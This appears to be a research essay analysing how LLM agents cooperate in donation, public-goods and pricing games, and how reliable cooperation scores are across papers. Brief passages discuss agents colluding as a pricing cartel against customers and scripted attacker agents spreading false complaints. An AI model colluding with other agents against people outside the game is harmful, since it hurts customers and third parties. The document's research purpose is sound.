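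The four traditional models contributed 15.4 tokens on average and earned 45.5. The reasoning models, counting o3-mini's three effort settings separately, contributed 9.5 and earned 41.1. Within each category, though, larger contributions didn't reliably bring higher earnings. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, so the shortfall from that figure shows what the agents destroyed:

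| Model | Contribution | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

This calculation assumes that agents in the group without sanctions also received the second 20 tokens. The published payoffs seem to require this assumption, because agents running on o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time, and without the extra tokens their payoff could have averaged at most about 29.

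GPT-4o contributed a middling amount but earned the most of any model, because its agents hardly ever punished. At high effort, o3-mini earned less than a group of complete free riders would have, though that figure comes from a single run. Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' poor results to individually rational strategies, which fits o1-mini's low contributions but fits o3-mini's punishments less well. A selfish agent has little reason to pay for punishment when the experimenters reshuffle everyone's labels each round, because it can't track whether the agents it punished change their behavior.

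### The reply from incentives

In response to Piedrahita and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models give help when a good reputation benefits them and withhold it when nothing supports future reciprocity, rather than being inherently less cooperative. On this account, Li and Shirado's single-round results are no cause for concern, because a selfish player should keep the 100 points. Keeping them leaves the player 50 points better off whatever the others do.

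The best evidence for the reply is how the cooperation ratio changes between conditions. The first column below is for the game with no gossip and no announced end, at γ = 0.99. The last three are for the game with gossip and no announced end.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
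| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini act almost exactly in line with the incentive view. They refuse to give in the first three columns, where giving can't benefit them, and give in the last two, where it can. GPT-4o Mini nearly always gives when there is gossip, no matter how little future rewards count.

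GPT-4o Mini may have reacted slightly to the game's known end. A ratio of 0.96 is about seven refusals in 180 decisions, and one last-round refusal in each of five runs would account for five of them. Refusing only in the last round would still be a response to the game's end, although selfish agents who could foresee that refusal would stop giving much earlier.

The other models don't consistently fit a split between reasoning models that follow incentives and chat models that don't. Kimi-K2, which Zhu and colleagues class as a reasoning model, gave 52% of the time at γ = 0.1, where no reputation can make up for the cost of a gift. LLaMA 4 Maverick gave less at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 0.1.

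The ratios of about 0.7 for Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 at γ = 0.99 are also lower than Zhu and colleagues' account suggests, but they aren't necessarily mistakes. Qwen3's average seems to mix runs in which nearly everyone gave with runs in which almost nobody did, and a selfish agent could have been right to follow the group in either case. Kimi-K2's ratio of 0.52 at γ = 0.1 is harder to defend.

The "reasoning" and "chat" labels are open to question, since Tewolde and colleagues treat a smaller Qwen3 Instruct model as non-reasoning. If Qwen3-235B-Instruct and Kimi-K2-Instruct belong with the chat models, the remaining reasoning models fit the theory very well, but there are only two of them.

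DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only model in the table tested with thinking both on and off, so it gives the cleanest comparison. With thinking off, it also gave nothing when there was no gossip or the end was known, and it gave 90% and 94% of the time at the two higher values of γ. The clearest difference is at γ = 0.1, where it gave 27% of the time with thinking off and never with thinking on. Chat models in this experiment also write a short justification before they choose, so both versions did some reasoning before answering.

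The samples are small too, and may be smaller than the five runs that Zhu and colleagues report. At γ = 0.1, o4-mini's average image score is −3.94, which is consistent with one gift across four runs. Across five runs, one gift would give −3.96 and two would give −3.91. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's image score of 2.37 with thinking on at γ = 0.5 fits three runs but not four or five.

Even if the reply is right about incentives, it doesn't fully answer the earlier studies. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to be selfish, so an agent that refused was following instructions. Li and Shirado, and Piedrahita and colleagues, gave their models no goal, so the models had to choose one. An owner might want an agent that can work out when giving benefits it, and still be unhappy to find that it treats everything as a contest for points when given no goal.

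### Two standards for one set of arrows

Equilibrium can't be the reason for the upward arrows, because when agents gossip, the game has no known end and γ is high, both universal giving and universal refusal can be equilibria. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they prefer cooperation here because it brings higher average payoffs.

Where the arrows point up, they mark higher scores as better, which is the welfare view. Where they point down, they mark lower scores as better because these are closer to the equilibrium of defection, which is the incentive view. The arrows beside the two earnings scores would always point up if the welfare view were used throughout, while the incentive view would leave no arrows in the tables where both outcomes are equilibria.

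A downward arrow, meaning that lower is better, is easier to defend for the cooperation ratio than for the return. When giving can't benefit the donor, a selfish agent makes a mistake each time it gives, so a lower ratio means fewer mistakes. A high return mostly shows that an agent's partners were generous, and receiving gifts isn't a mistake.

Following the arrow literally gives the wrong ranking at γ = 0.1. The lowest average return there is o4-mini's −0.03, so o4-mini would rank above DeepSeek with thinking on, which has a return of 0.00. But o4-mini's return is below zero only because an agent gave something away. A lone agent that always gives while everyone else refuses would have an even lower return, but it would not be the most rational player in the group.

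### What an agent could gain by changing alone

The incentive view needs a score that measures mistakes directly. An agent's gain from deviating is the highest expected return it could get by changing its own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs, minus the expected return it gets now:

gain = (best return against the others' strategies) − (current return).

The gain is never negative, because an agent can always keep its current strategy. If the gain is zero for every agent, the group is in equilibrium. If it is small for every agent, the group is close to equilibrium, in the sense that no agent could do much better for itself by switching strategy.

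Take a donor in the game without gossip, and suppose that its refusals don't change how its later partners treat it. Every gift then costs it 1 unit and brings nothing back. Over the eight recorded interactions at γ = 0.99, an agent that always gives and starts as donor could save the discounted cost of its four gifts, 3.88 units, by always refusing. An agent that starts as recipient could save 3.84, and the average for the group is 3.86. An agent that gives only some of the time could save roughly that share of 3.86:

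| Group without gossip, γ = 0.99 | Average return | Average gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini (gives 36% of the time) | 5.55 | about 1.4 |
| Everybody gives | 15.44 | 3.86 |

Readers who hold either view can use this table without a reversed arrow. GPT-4o Mini's agents each passed up about 1.4 units, which is a failure at their task. They also earned 5.55 units each, while agents that made no mistakes earned nothing.

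With gossip, whether an agent gains by refusing to give depends on how the others would then treat it. Suppose everyone gives at γ = 0.99, and one agent that starts as donor considers always refusing. If the others still helped it every time, its return would rise from 15.33 to about 19.2. That return would fall in proportion to how often they withheld help, so refusing would raise the agent's return only if they helped it more than about 80% of the time.

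We can't infer how often they would help it from the log of a group that always gives. A defector might do well among GPT-4o Mini's agents and badly among DeepSeek's, and we need a test like the one with the greedy agent to find out.

### Irrational and richer

Defenders of the welfare view can point out that the agents who made mistakes earned more. If the purpose of rational play is to earn a high return, it seems strange to prefer a group that earns 0 to one that earns 15.

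The usual answer is that generous agents do well only among other generous agents. That is true, but they can tolerate quite a lot of bad company. Suppose that m of the nine agents always give, the rest never do, and nobody reacts to anyone's record. Without discounting, the average totals over eight interactions are

- 2.5(m − 1) − 4 for an agent that gives
- 2.5m for an agent that refuses.

With one free rider among eight givers, the free rider gets 20 units and the givers average 13.5. If only three of the nine agents give, the givers still average 1 unit, more than they would get if all nine defected. The givers' average falls below zero only when there are one or two of them.

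However, the free riders do better than the givers in each of these groups. Anyone choosing a model for their own agent would pick the one that refuses to give, and if everyone chooses that way, they all end up with 0. The welfare view is sound advice for someone who can choose how the whole group behaves, and the incentive view for someone who controls a single agent and can't influence the rest.

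Li and Shirado observed a milder version of this in their mixed groups. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents they played with, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. GPT-4o's cooperation fell over the ten rounds while o1's rose, and in groups with two of each, the overall cooperation rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

### Newer models and better rules

Tewolde and colleagues take the incentive view as given and look for rules under which selfish agents would cooperate anyway. Their benchmark, *CoopEval*, covers six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They tell each model to maximise its own points. The models play four games (a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game) in their plain form and then with added rules:

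- Repetition: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but players see what their partner did recently. In a fuller version they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players can hand over their move to a mediator, whose published plan depends on how many others do the same.
- Contracts: players agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

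Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts. For mediation and contracts, the models write the proposals themselves and vote on them.

The benchmark's main score is a normalised payoff, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues calculate it once with all six models equally common, and again after simulating 1,000 steps of selection, in which models that earn more become more common. They don't run this simulation for reputation.

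| Rules | Average payoff, models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the plain games, all the models except GPT-4o, including Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, defected nearly every time. The gap that Li and Shirado found between chat and reasoning models had therefore almost disappeared. Chat models may have changed since GPT-4o, or the instruction to maximise points may have removed the difference. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, so its results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

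GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the plain games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Its average payoff was −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, because the other models exploited it. Selection then removed it from the population, whose average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the same selection process led to almost complete cooperation. Choosing models by their individual earnings can therefore hurt or help the group, depending on the rules, so designers have a reason to work on the rules as well as the models.

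The results partly support Zhu and colleagues. The same models that defected in the plain games cooperated much more when the rules made it worthwhile, and they mostly gave self-interest as their reason. But the fuller reputation system scored 0.23 and contracts scored 0.80, although in theory both can sustain cooperation equally well. In the reputation games, models were also less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history, which is hard to explain as careful attention to incentives.

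A lower chance of another round also went with more cooperation in the reputation games, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found when they lowered γ. The two findings don't strictly conflict. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 a round, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. If defection ends cooperation for good, cooperating is worthwhile when

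2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5,

where δ is the chance of another round. Tewolde and colleagues tried values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so cooperation was always above this threshold. Zhu and colleagues' values of γ lie on both sides of theirs.

Individual scores also need careful interpretation. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. A model that scores above 1 earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, so some of its income must have come at other players' expense.

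### Scoring the response, and naming the goal

Part of this dispute is about facts, and better scoring could resolve it. If the question is whether a model follows incentives, the natural score is the change in its cooperation ratio when the incentives change. The ALIGN results allow three such comparisons, each between a condition where giving can be sustained and one where it can't:

| Model | Gossip added | Known end removed | γ raised from 0.1 to 0.99 |
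|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| o4-mini | +0.98 | +0.96 | +0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | +0.94 | +0.94 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.65 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | +0.73 | +0.73 | +0.21 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +0.94 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.52 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +0.63 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Interpreting a model's behaviour takes more than one comparison. The last two columns suggest that GPT-4o Mini responds to the presence of gossip but hardly at all to whether gossip can affect its future income. From the first column alone, it would seem to follow incentives fairly well.

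A sharper test would use values of γ just below and just above the threshold of 0.2. A model that works out the value of a reputation should switch to cooperating near that point, while one that associates a high discount factor with cooperation might switch anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The prompts should otherwise be identical, and some runs should include defectors, so that a model can't score well by giving to everyone whenever γ is high.

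A change score still doesn't measure whether following incentives is desirable. DeepSeek with thinking on has the best possible score in the table, but its agents earned nothing in three of the five conditions. Researchers have to decide what counts as a good result, preferably before the run. If an agent is meant to serve one owner, they could report the owner's return and the gain from deviating. If they are designing a platform for all its users, the group's average payoff is a better choice, along with a measure of how unequally the agents share it.

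Less cooperation can also be the better result. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate with each other at the expense of people outside the game. In their pricing game, the cooperative outcome is for both players to name the highest price, $5. If the players were real sellers, they would be acting as a cartel, and a lower cooperation ratio would be better for their customers.

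## Whether a score describes the model or the experiment

With gossip and no announced end, GPT-4o Mini had a cooperation ratio of 0.99 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had one of 0.60. If the score measures a trait that a model would carry into other tasks, GPT-4o Mini is the more cooperative model. But the score may instead measure the model together with its prompt, its partners and the rules of the game, in which case changing any of these could change the score. Anyone choosing a model from a published table needs to know which interpretation is right, because their own prompts and partners will differ from the experimenters'.

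### The case for a trait

Zhu and colleagues gave all eight models the same prompts within each condition, so different instructions can't explain why two models in one table have different scores. With the temperature at 0, random word choice should explain little of the difference either. And they ran the same models through several games. The figures below are for games with gossip and no announced end:

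| Model | Donation game | Two-way game | Share invested | High-quality production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
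| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The models rank similarly in the first two columns, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical order. DeepSeek with thinking on ranks first or ties for first in every game, and Gemini is always last or close to last. For these two, it seems reasonable to treat the score as describing the model.

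For the other models, a score in one game is a less reliable guide to behavior in another. GPT-4o Mini gave almost every time in both donation games, but its sellers supplied high quality less often than any other model's. Kimi-K2 invested nothing but supplied high quality 99% of the time. LLaMA 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.94 in one donation game and 0.17 in the other, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.11, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

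Incentives don't obviously explain LLaMA's drop either. In the two-way game, an agent that refuses saves c now and, if nobody ever helps it again, loses b − c at every later interaction. Cooperating therefore pays if

c ≤ γ(b − c) / (1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ c/b.

That is the same threshold of 0.2 as in the one-way game, but the prompts differ. One describes a "donation game", and the other a "prisoner's dilemma" in which agents answer C or D. The prisoner's dilemma prompt adds that other agents' welfare "carries no intrinsic weight". The groups had five agents instead of nine, and both players in each meeting wrote gossip. Any of these differences could have affected LLaMA.

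At temperature 0, a model that leans only slightly towards giving may give every time, and a small change in wording may then make it refuse every time. This is somewhat simplified, because the models write a justification before they choose. Still, a ratio of 1.00 at temperature 0 doesn't show that a model is strongly inclined to give.

### Removing parts of the prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested how much two parts of their set-up mattered. One set of runs omitted the passage on how to look for an equilibrium, and another omitted the reflection step, in which agents review what has happened and store their conclusions in memory. The donation game was otherwise the same, with gossip and no announced end.

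| Model | Full prompt | No equilibrium passage | No reflection step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

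The first four models scored between 0.94 and 1.00 throughout. The other four models' scores changed a lot, and in different directions. Kimi-K2 scored 13 points higher than Gemini with the full prompt but 98 points lower without the reflection step.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium passage doesn't have a significant effect on cooperation. This holds for the average over the eight models (0.86 with the passage and 0.83 without it), but LLaMA's ratio fell and Gemini's rose. Across the 24 ratios in the table, the choice of model accounts for 62% of the variance, and the choice of prompt, averaged over models, for only 3%. The remaining 35% comes from models reacting differently to the same change, and from chance.

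Chance could account for several of the changes. Gemini's rise without the equilibrium passage is about 1.4 times its standard error, and Kimi-K2's fall is about 1.1 times. But Kimi-K2 also fell in the two-way game when the passage was missing, from 0.70 to 0.14, so the passage probably helps it cooperate. Gemini's rise did not recur in that game (0.23 with the passage, 0.25 without). The collapse of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 without reflection is the clearest result, since neither model gave in any run.

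The comparison between chat and reasoning models also depends on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models aren't inherently less cooperative, contrasting DeepSeek's score of 1.00 with Gemini's 0.60. With the full prompt, the four chat models averaged 0.87 and the four reasoning models 0.85. Without the reflection step, the chat models averaged 0.99 and the reasoning models 0.49.

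### One sentence about two symbols

In another test, recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1 instead of written gossip. Zhu and colleagues ran this once without explaining the symbols and once with a shared convention that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a negative one.

| Model | Written gossip | 0 or 1, unexplained | 0 or 1, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
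| GPT-4o Mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The explanation raised o4-mini's rate of giving from a fifth of the time to nearly every time. In one published example without it, an o4-mini donor refused to give because no convention guaranteed that giving would improve its reputation. The recipient, also running on o4-mini, then sent a 0 to warn others, as the convention would have required. The agents could have relied on the ordinary meaning of the symbols, but the donor could not be sure that others would.

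Zhu and colleagues also conclude that binary signals can't fully replace written gossip, because four models gave less even with the convention. Those drops were each about one standard error or less, and the other four models gave at least as often as before. The evidence that agents need a shared meaning for the signals is much stronger than the evidence that they need written gossip.

Models have learned from their training text what praise and complaints imply, so written gossip already has a shared meaning for them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may depend on this. Gupta and colleagues similarly worry that when a game states its payoffs, models may recall a familiar strategy from training instead of working one out. They therefore did not tell agents the payoff rules of their fishing game, and agents had to infer the effects of their actions from what happened.

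### Roles, settings and the partner's name

Other researchers have deliberately changed the prompt to see how much behaviour would change. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 roles such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader before it played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of dividing money. Across 32,400 observations, GPT-3.5 generally gave more in the altruistic and cooperative roles than under a control prompt, and less in the selfish and competitive roles. The results varied somewhat between three versions of GPT-3.5, and the data convincingly supported only three of the ten hypotheses. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models.

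Phelps and Russell also describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari, who kept the games the same but changed the story around them. One story was a chat between friends, and the others involved company heads, industry leaders or rival colleagues. GPT-4 mostly responded to the logic of the game rather than the story, but in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated at the maximum rate with friends and at the minimum rate in the other three settings. A single average for GPT-4 would therefore depend on how many of the stories involved friends.

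The first study in *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied what each model was told about its partner. Two players each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and decided how many to put in a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player got back 0.8 of each point it contributed. They told each model that it was playing either another AI agent or itself. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3-235B. They also told each model to favour the common good or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction.

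Telling a model that it was playing itself changed its average contribution by up to about 4 points out of 10. For example, Sonnet 4 with the selfish prompt, playing GPT-4o with the common-good prompt, contributed 3.85 points more when told this. Apart from Llama, models told they were playing themselves tended to contribute more if they had the selfish prompt and less if they had the common-good prompt.

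Then Long and Teplica noticed that Sonnet 4 kept commenting on the reminders it received each round. In one game it mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". They repeated the study with reworded prompts, no reminders and no request for reasoning, and the earlier figure of 3.85 became −0.32. Long and Teplica describe the differences in the repeat as slightly less pronounced, but in their published averages, the average size of the effect across all 36 combinations of model and prompts fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. The effect also reversed direction in 14 combinations, though many of those effects were small to begin with.

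Several things changed at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The repeat also introduced a new confound, because its selfish prompt told models to "maximize" their points when the partner was unnamed and to "prioritize" them when it was named. On this evidence, a model's reaction to its partner's identity is no more stable across prompts than its cooperation ratio.

### What self-play leaves out

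All nine agents in an ordinary ALIGN run use the same model, so every gift goes from one copy to another. The model's score as a giver and its score as a receiver come from the same events. With two models, A and B, there are four giving rates to learn. Write g_AB for how often A gives to B, and let x be the share of A's partners that run on A. If agents are equally often donor and recipient, A's expected reward per own interaction is

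½ × [b(x·g_AA + (1 − x)·g_BA) − c(x·g_AA + (1 − x)·g_AB)].

In self-play x is 1, and with b = 5 and c = 1 this reduces to 2g_AA. A self-play score therefore does not depend on the other three rates. With eight models, self-play covers eight of the 64 rates.

Suppose models A and B always give to their own copies, A always gives to B, and B gives to A half the time. Both earn 2.00 in self-play, but in an equal mix A earns about 1.38 and B about 2.13.

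B might plausibly treat A differently because of gossip. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, recipients on chat models mostly stayed neutral about refusals. In a mixed group, donors that expect recipients to criticize defectors might therefore take a neutral comment as a good sign. The giving rates could then change with the mix of models, so even all 64 rates measured in pairs might not predict what a group of several models would do.

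The attack by two colluding agents comes closer to a mixed population, although the attackers follow a script. The reported score is the gap between the ordinary agents' average earnings and the attackers', and it was positive for most models. Suppose that the group of nine includes both attackers, that ordinary agents help each other with probability p, and that they help attackers with probability h. Without discounting, and averaging over who goes first, an ordinary agent earns 12p − h and an attacker earns 17.5h, so

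gap = 12p − 18.5h.

If ordinary agents always help each other, the gap stays positive until they help attackers about 65% of the time, so a positive gap doesn't mean that they refuse to help attackers. A gap of 6 can mean that ordinary agents always help each other and help attackers about a third of the time, or that the false complaints have halved the help among ordinary agents and nobody helps the attackers. Publishing p and h separately would show whether the false complaints had done any damage.

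Some evaluations mix models. Tewolde and colleagues averaged each model's payoff over a population of six, and Li and Shirado varied how many members of a group ran on o1. In Long and Teplica's two-player games, models differed in how they responded to their partners. In the version with reworded prompts, GPT-4o's contributions held steady or rose under the neutral and common-good prompts, regardless of how Sonnet 4 played. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen3 roughly matched what Llama contributed, so its average partly reflects Llama's behaviour.

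Long and Teplica also ran games in which four copies of one model played each other. Sonnet 4 with the common-good prompt contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that it was playing itself. In the two-player studies, being told this had slightly reduced its contributions when its partner had the same prompt. The statement was true in the four-player games, but the larger group may also have changed the incentives. If the multiplier was still 1.6, each point contributed returned only 0.4 of a point to the contributor.

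### Five runs and 180 decisions

If all 180 decisions from the five runs of 36 were independent, a cooperation ratio of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Zhu and colleagues calculated Gemini's error across runs and published a value of 0.22.

The error is so much larger because decisions within a run affect each other. A refusal in the first round may lead to a complaint that every later donor can read, and a gift may lead to praise. In one published explanation, a Gemini donor refused because it saw no history and no way for others to retaliate, although it had read that messages would be public. A run that opens with such a refusal may become less cooperative than one that opens with a gift.

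We can estimate how many independent decisions would be as informative as the actual ones:

equivalent number = p(1 − p) / (standard error)².

For Gemini this is 0.24/0.0484, or about five. For DeepSeek with thinking off, it is nearly 100. Gemini's 180 decisions therefore carry hardly more information than one decision per run would, so researchers should treat the run as the unit of analysis. Once everyone in a run has stopped giving, more rounds add very little information.

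Gemini's error is close to the 0.245 that three fully cooperative runs and two fully defecting ones would give, so perhaps no run had a ratio near its mean. This inference assumes five runs, the number the paper states. But Qwen3's image score has an error of 1.88, and five runs with its mean can't produce an error above 1.84, so at least that average may come from fewer runs. If Gemini had only four runs, ratios of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 would also give a mean of 0.60 and an error of about 0.23. Publishing each run's ratio would show whether any run was close to the mean.

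Either way, the uncertainty is large. If three of five runs are cooperative, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a cooperative run goes from about 15% to 95%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take almost 100 runs if each run were either fully cooperative or fully uncooperative. Five cooperative runs out of five give a standard error of 0.00, but are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%. DeepSeek's perfect score is more convincing than a single set of five such runs because it recurred under several prompts.

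The other three scores don't provide independent confirmation. With four donor turns per agent, the average image score is four less than eight times the cooperation ratio, so its error is eight times as large. Gemini's image score of 0.83 ± 1.75 is therefore no less certain than its ratio of 0.60 ± 0.22. The mean is small relative to the error because a ratio of 0.50 gives an image score of 0. Gemini's reward of 1.21 ± 0.44 and return of 9.32 ± 3.37 mostly reflect the same variation between runs in other units.

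### The same behaviour on different scales

Kimi-K2 behaved similarly in the one-way and two-way donation games, but a reader who looked only at its reward per round would think that it did almost twice as well in the second:

| Score | Kimi-K2, donation game | Kimi-K2, two-way game | Full cooperation, donation game | Full cooperation, two-way game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation ratio | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
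| Image score | 1.81 | 1.60 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Reward per round | 1.45 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Discounted return | 11.21 | 11.04 | 15.44 | 15.76 |

The image scores have the same maximum only because the group sizes happen to give each agent four decisions in both games. With nine agents, the two-way game would have a maximum image score of 8. The group sizes also explain why the returns are close.

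Dividing each score by its value under full cooperation puts the rewards on the same scale, at 0.73 and 0.70, but it doesn't make the games equally difficult or the prompts equivalent. Without gossip, GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time in the donation game and 91% in the two-way game, a difference that a change of units can't explain.

### What must match

To compare two models, researchers should keep everything else the same, including the goal in the prompt, any hints, what agents can remember, the meaning of signals, the temperature and the partners. In self-play the partners change with the model, so a fair test of how each model treats others also needs a fixed set of partners. Researchers should record the exact model version and judge the difference between models against the variation between runs.

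Comparing scores across papers is harder. In Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, which included punishment and gave agents no stated goal, GPT-4o-mini contributed about 75% of its tokens. In the donation game with gossip, where agents were told to be selfish, it chose to give in 99% of its yes-or-no decisions. Because the measures and conditions differ, the 24-point difference does not measure the effect of gossip. Gupta and colleagues' survival time, which counts the rounds before the fish run out or an agent starves, has no counterpart in the donation game.

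One remedy is to run a few models from the earlier paper in the new set-up before comparing any others, including some known to react to changes. GPT-4o Mini scored 0.99 and 0.95 in the two donation games with gossip, so testing it alone would have made the games look interchangeable. Testing LLaMA 4 Maverick as well would have revealed the difference, since it scored 0.94 and 0.17.
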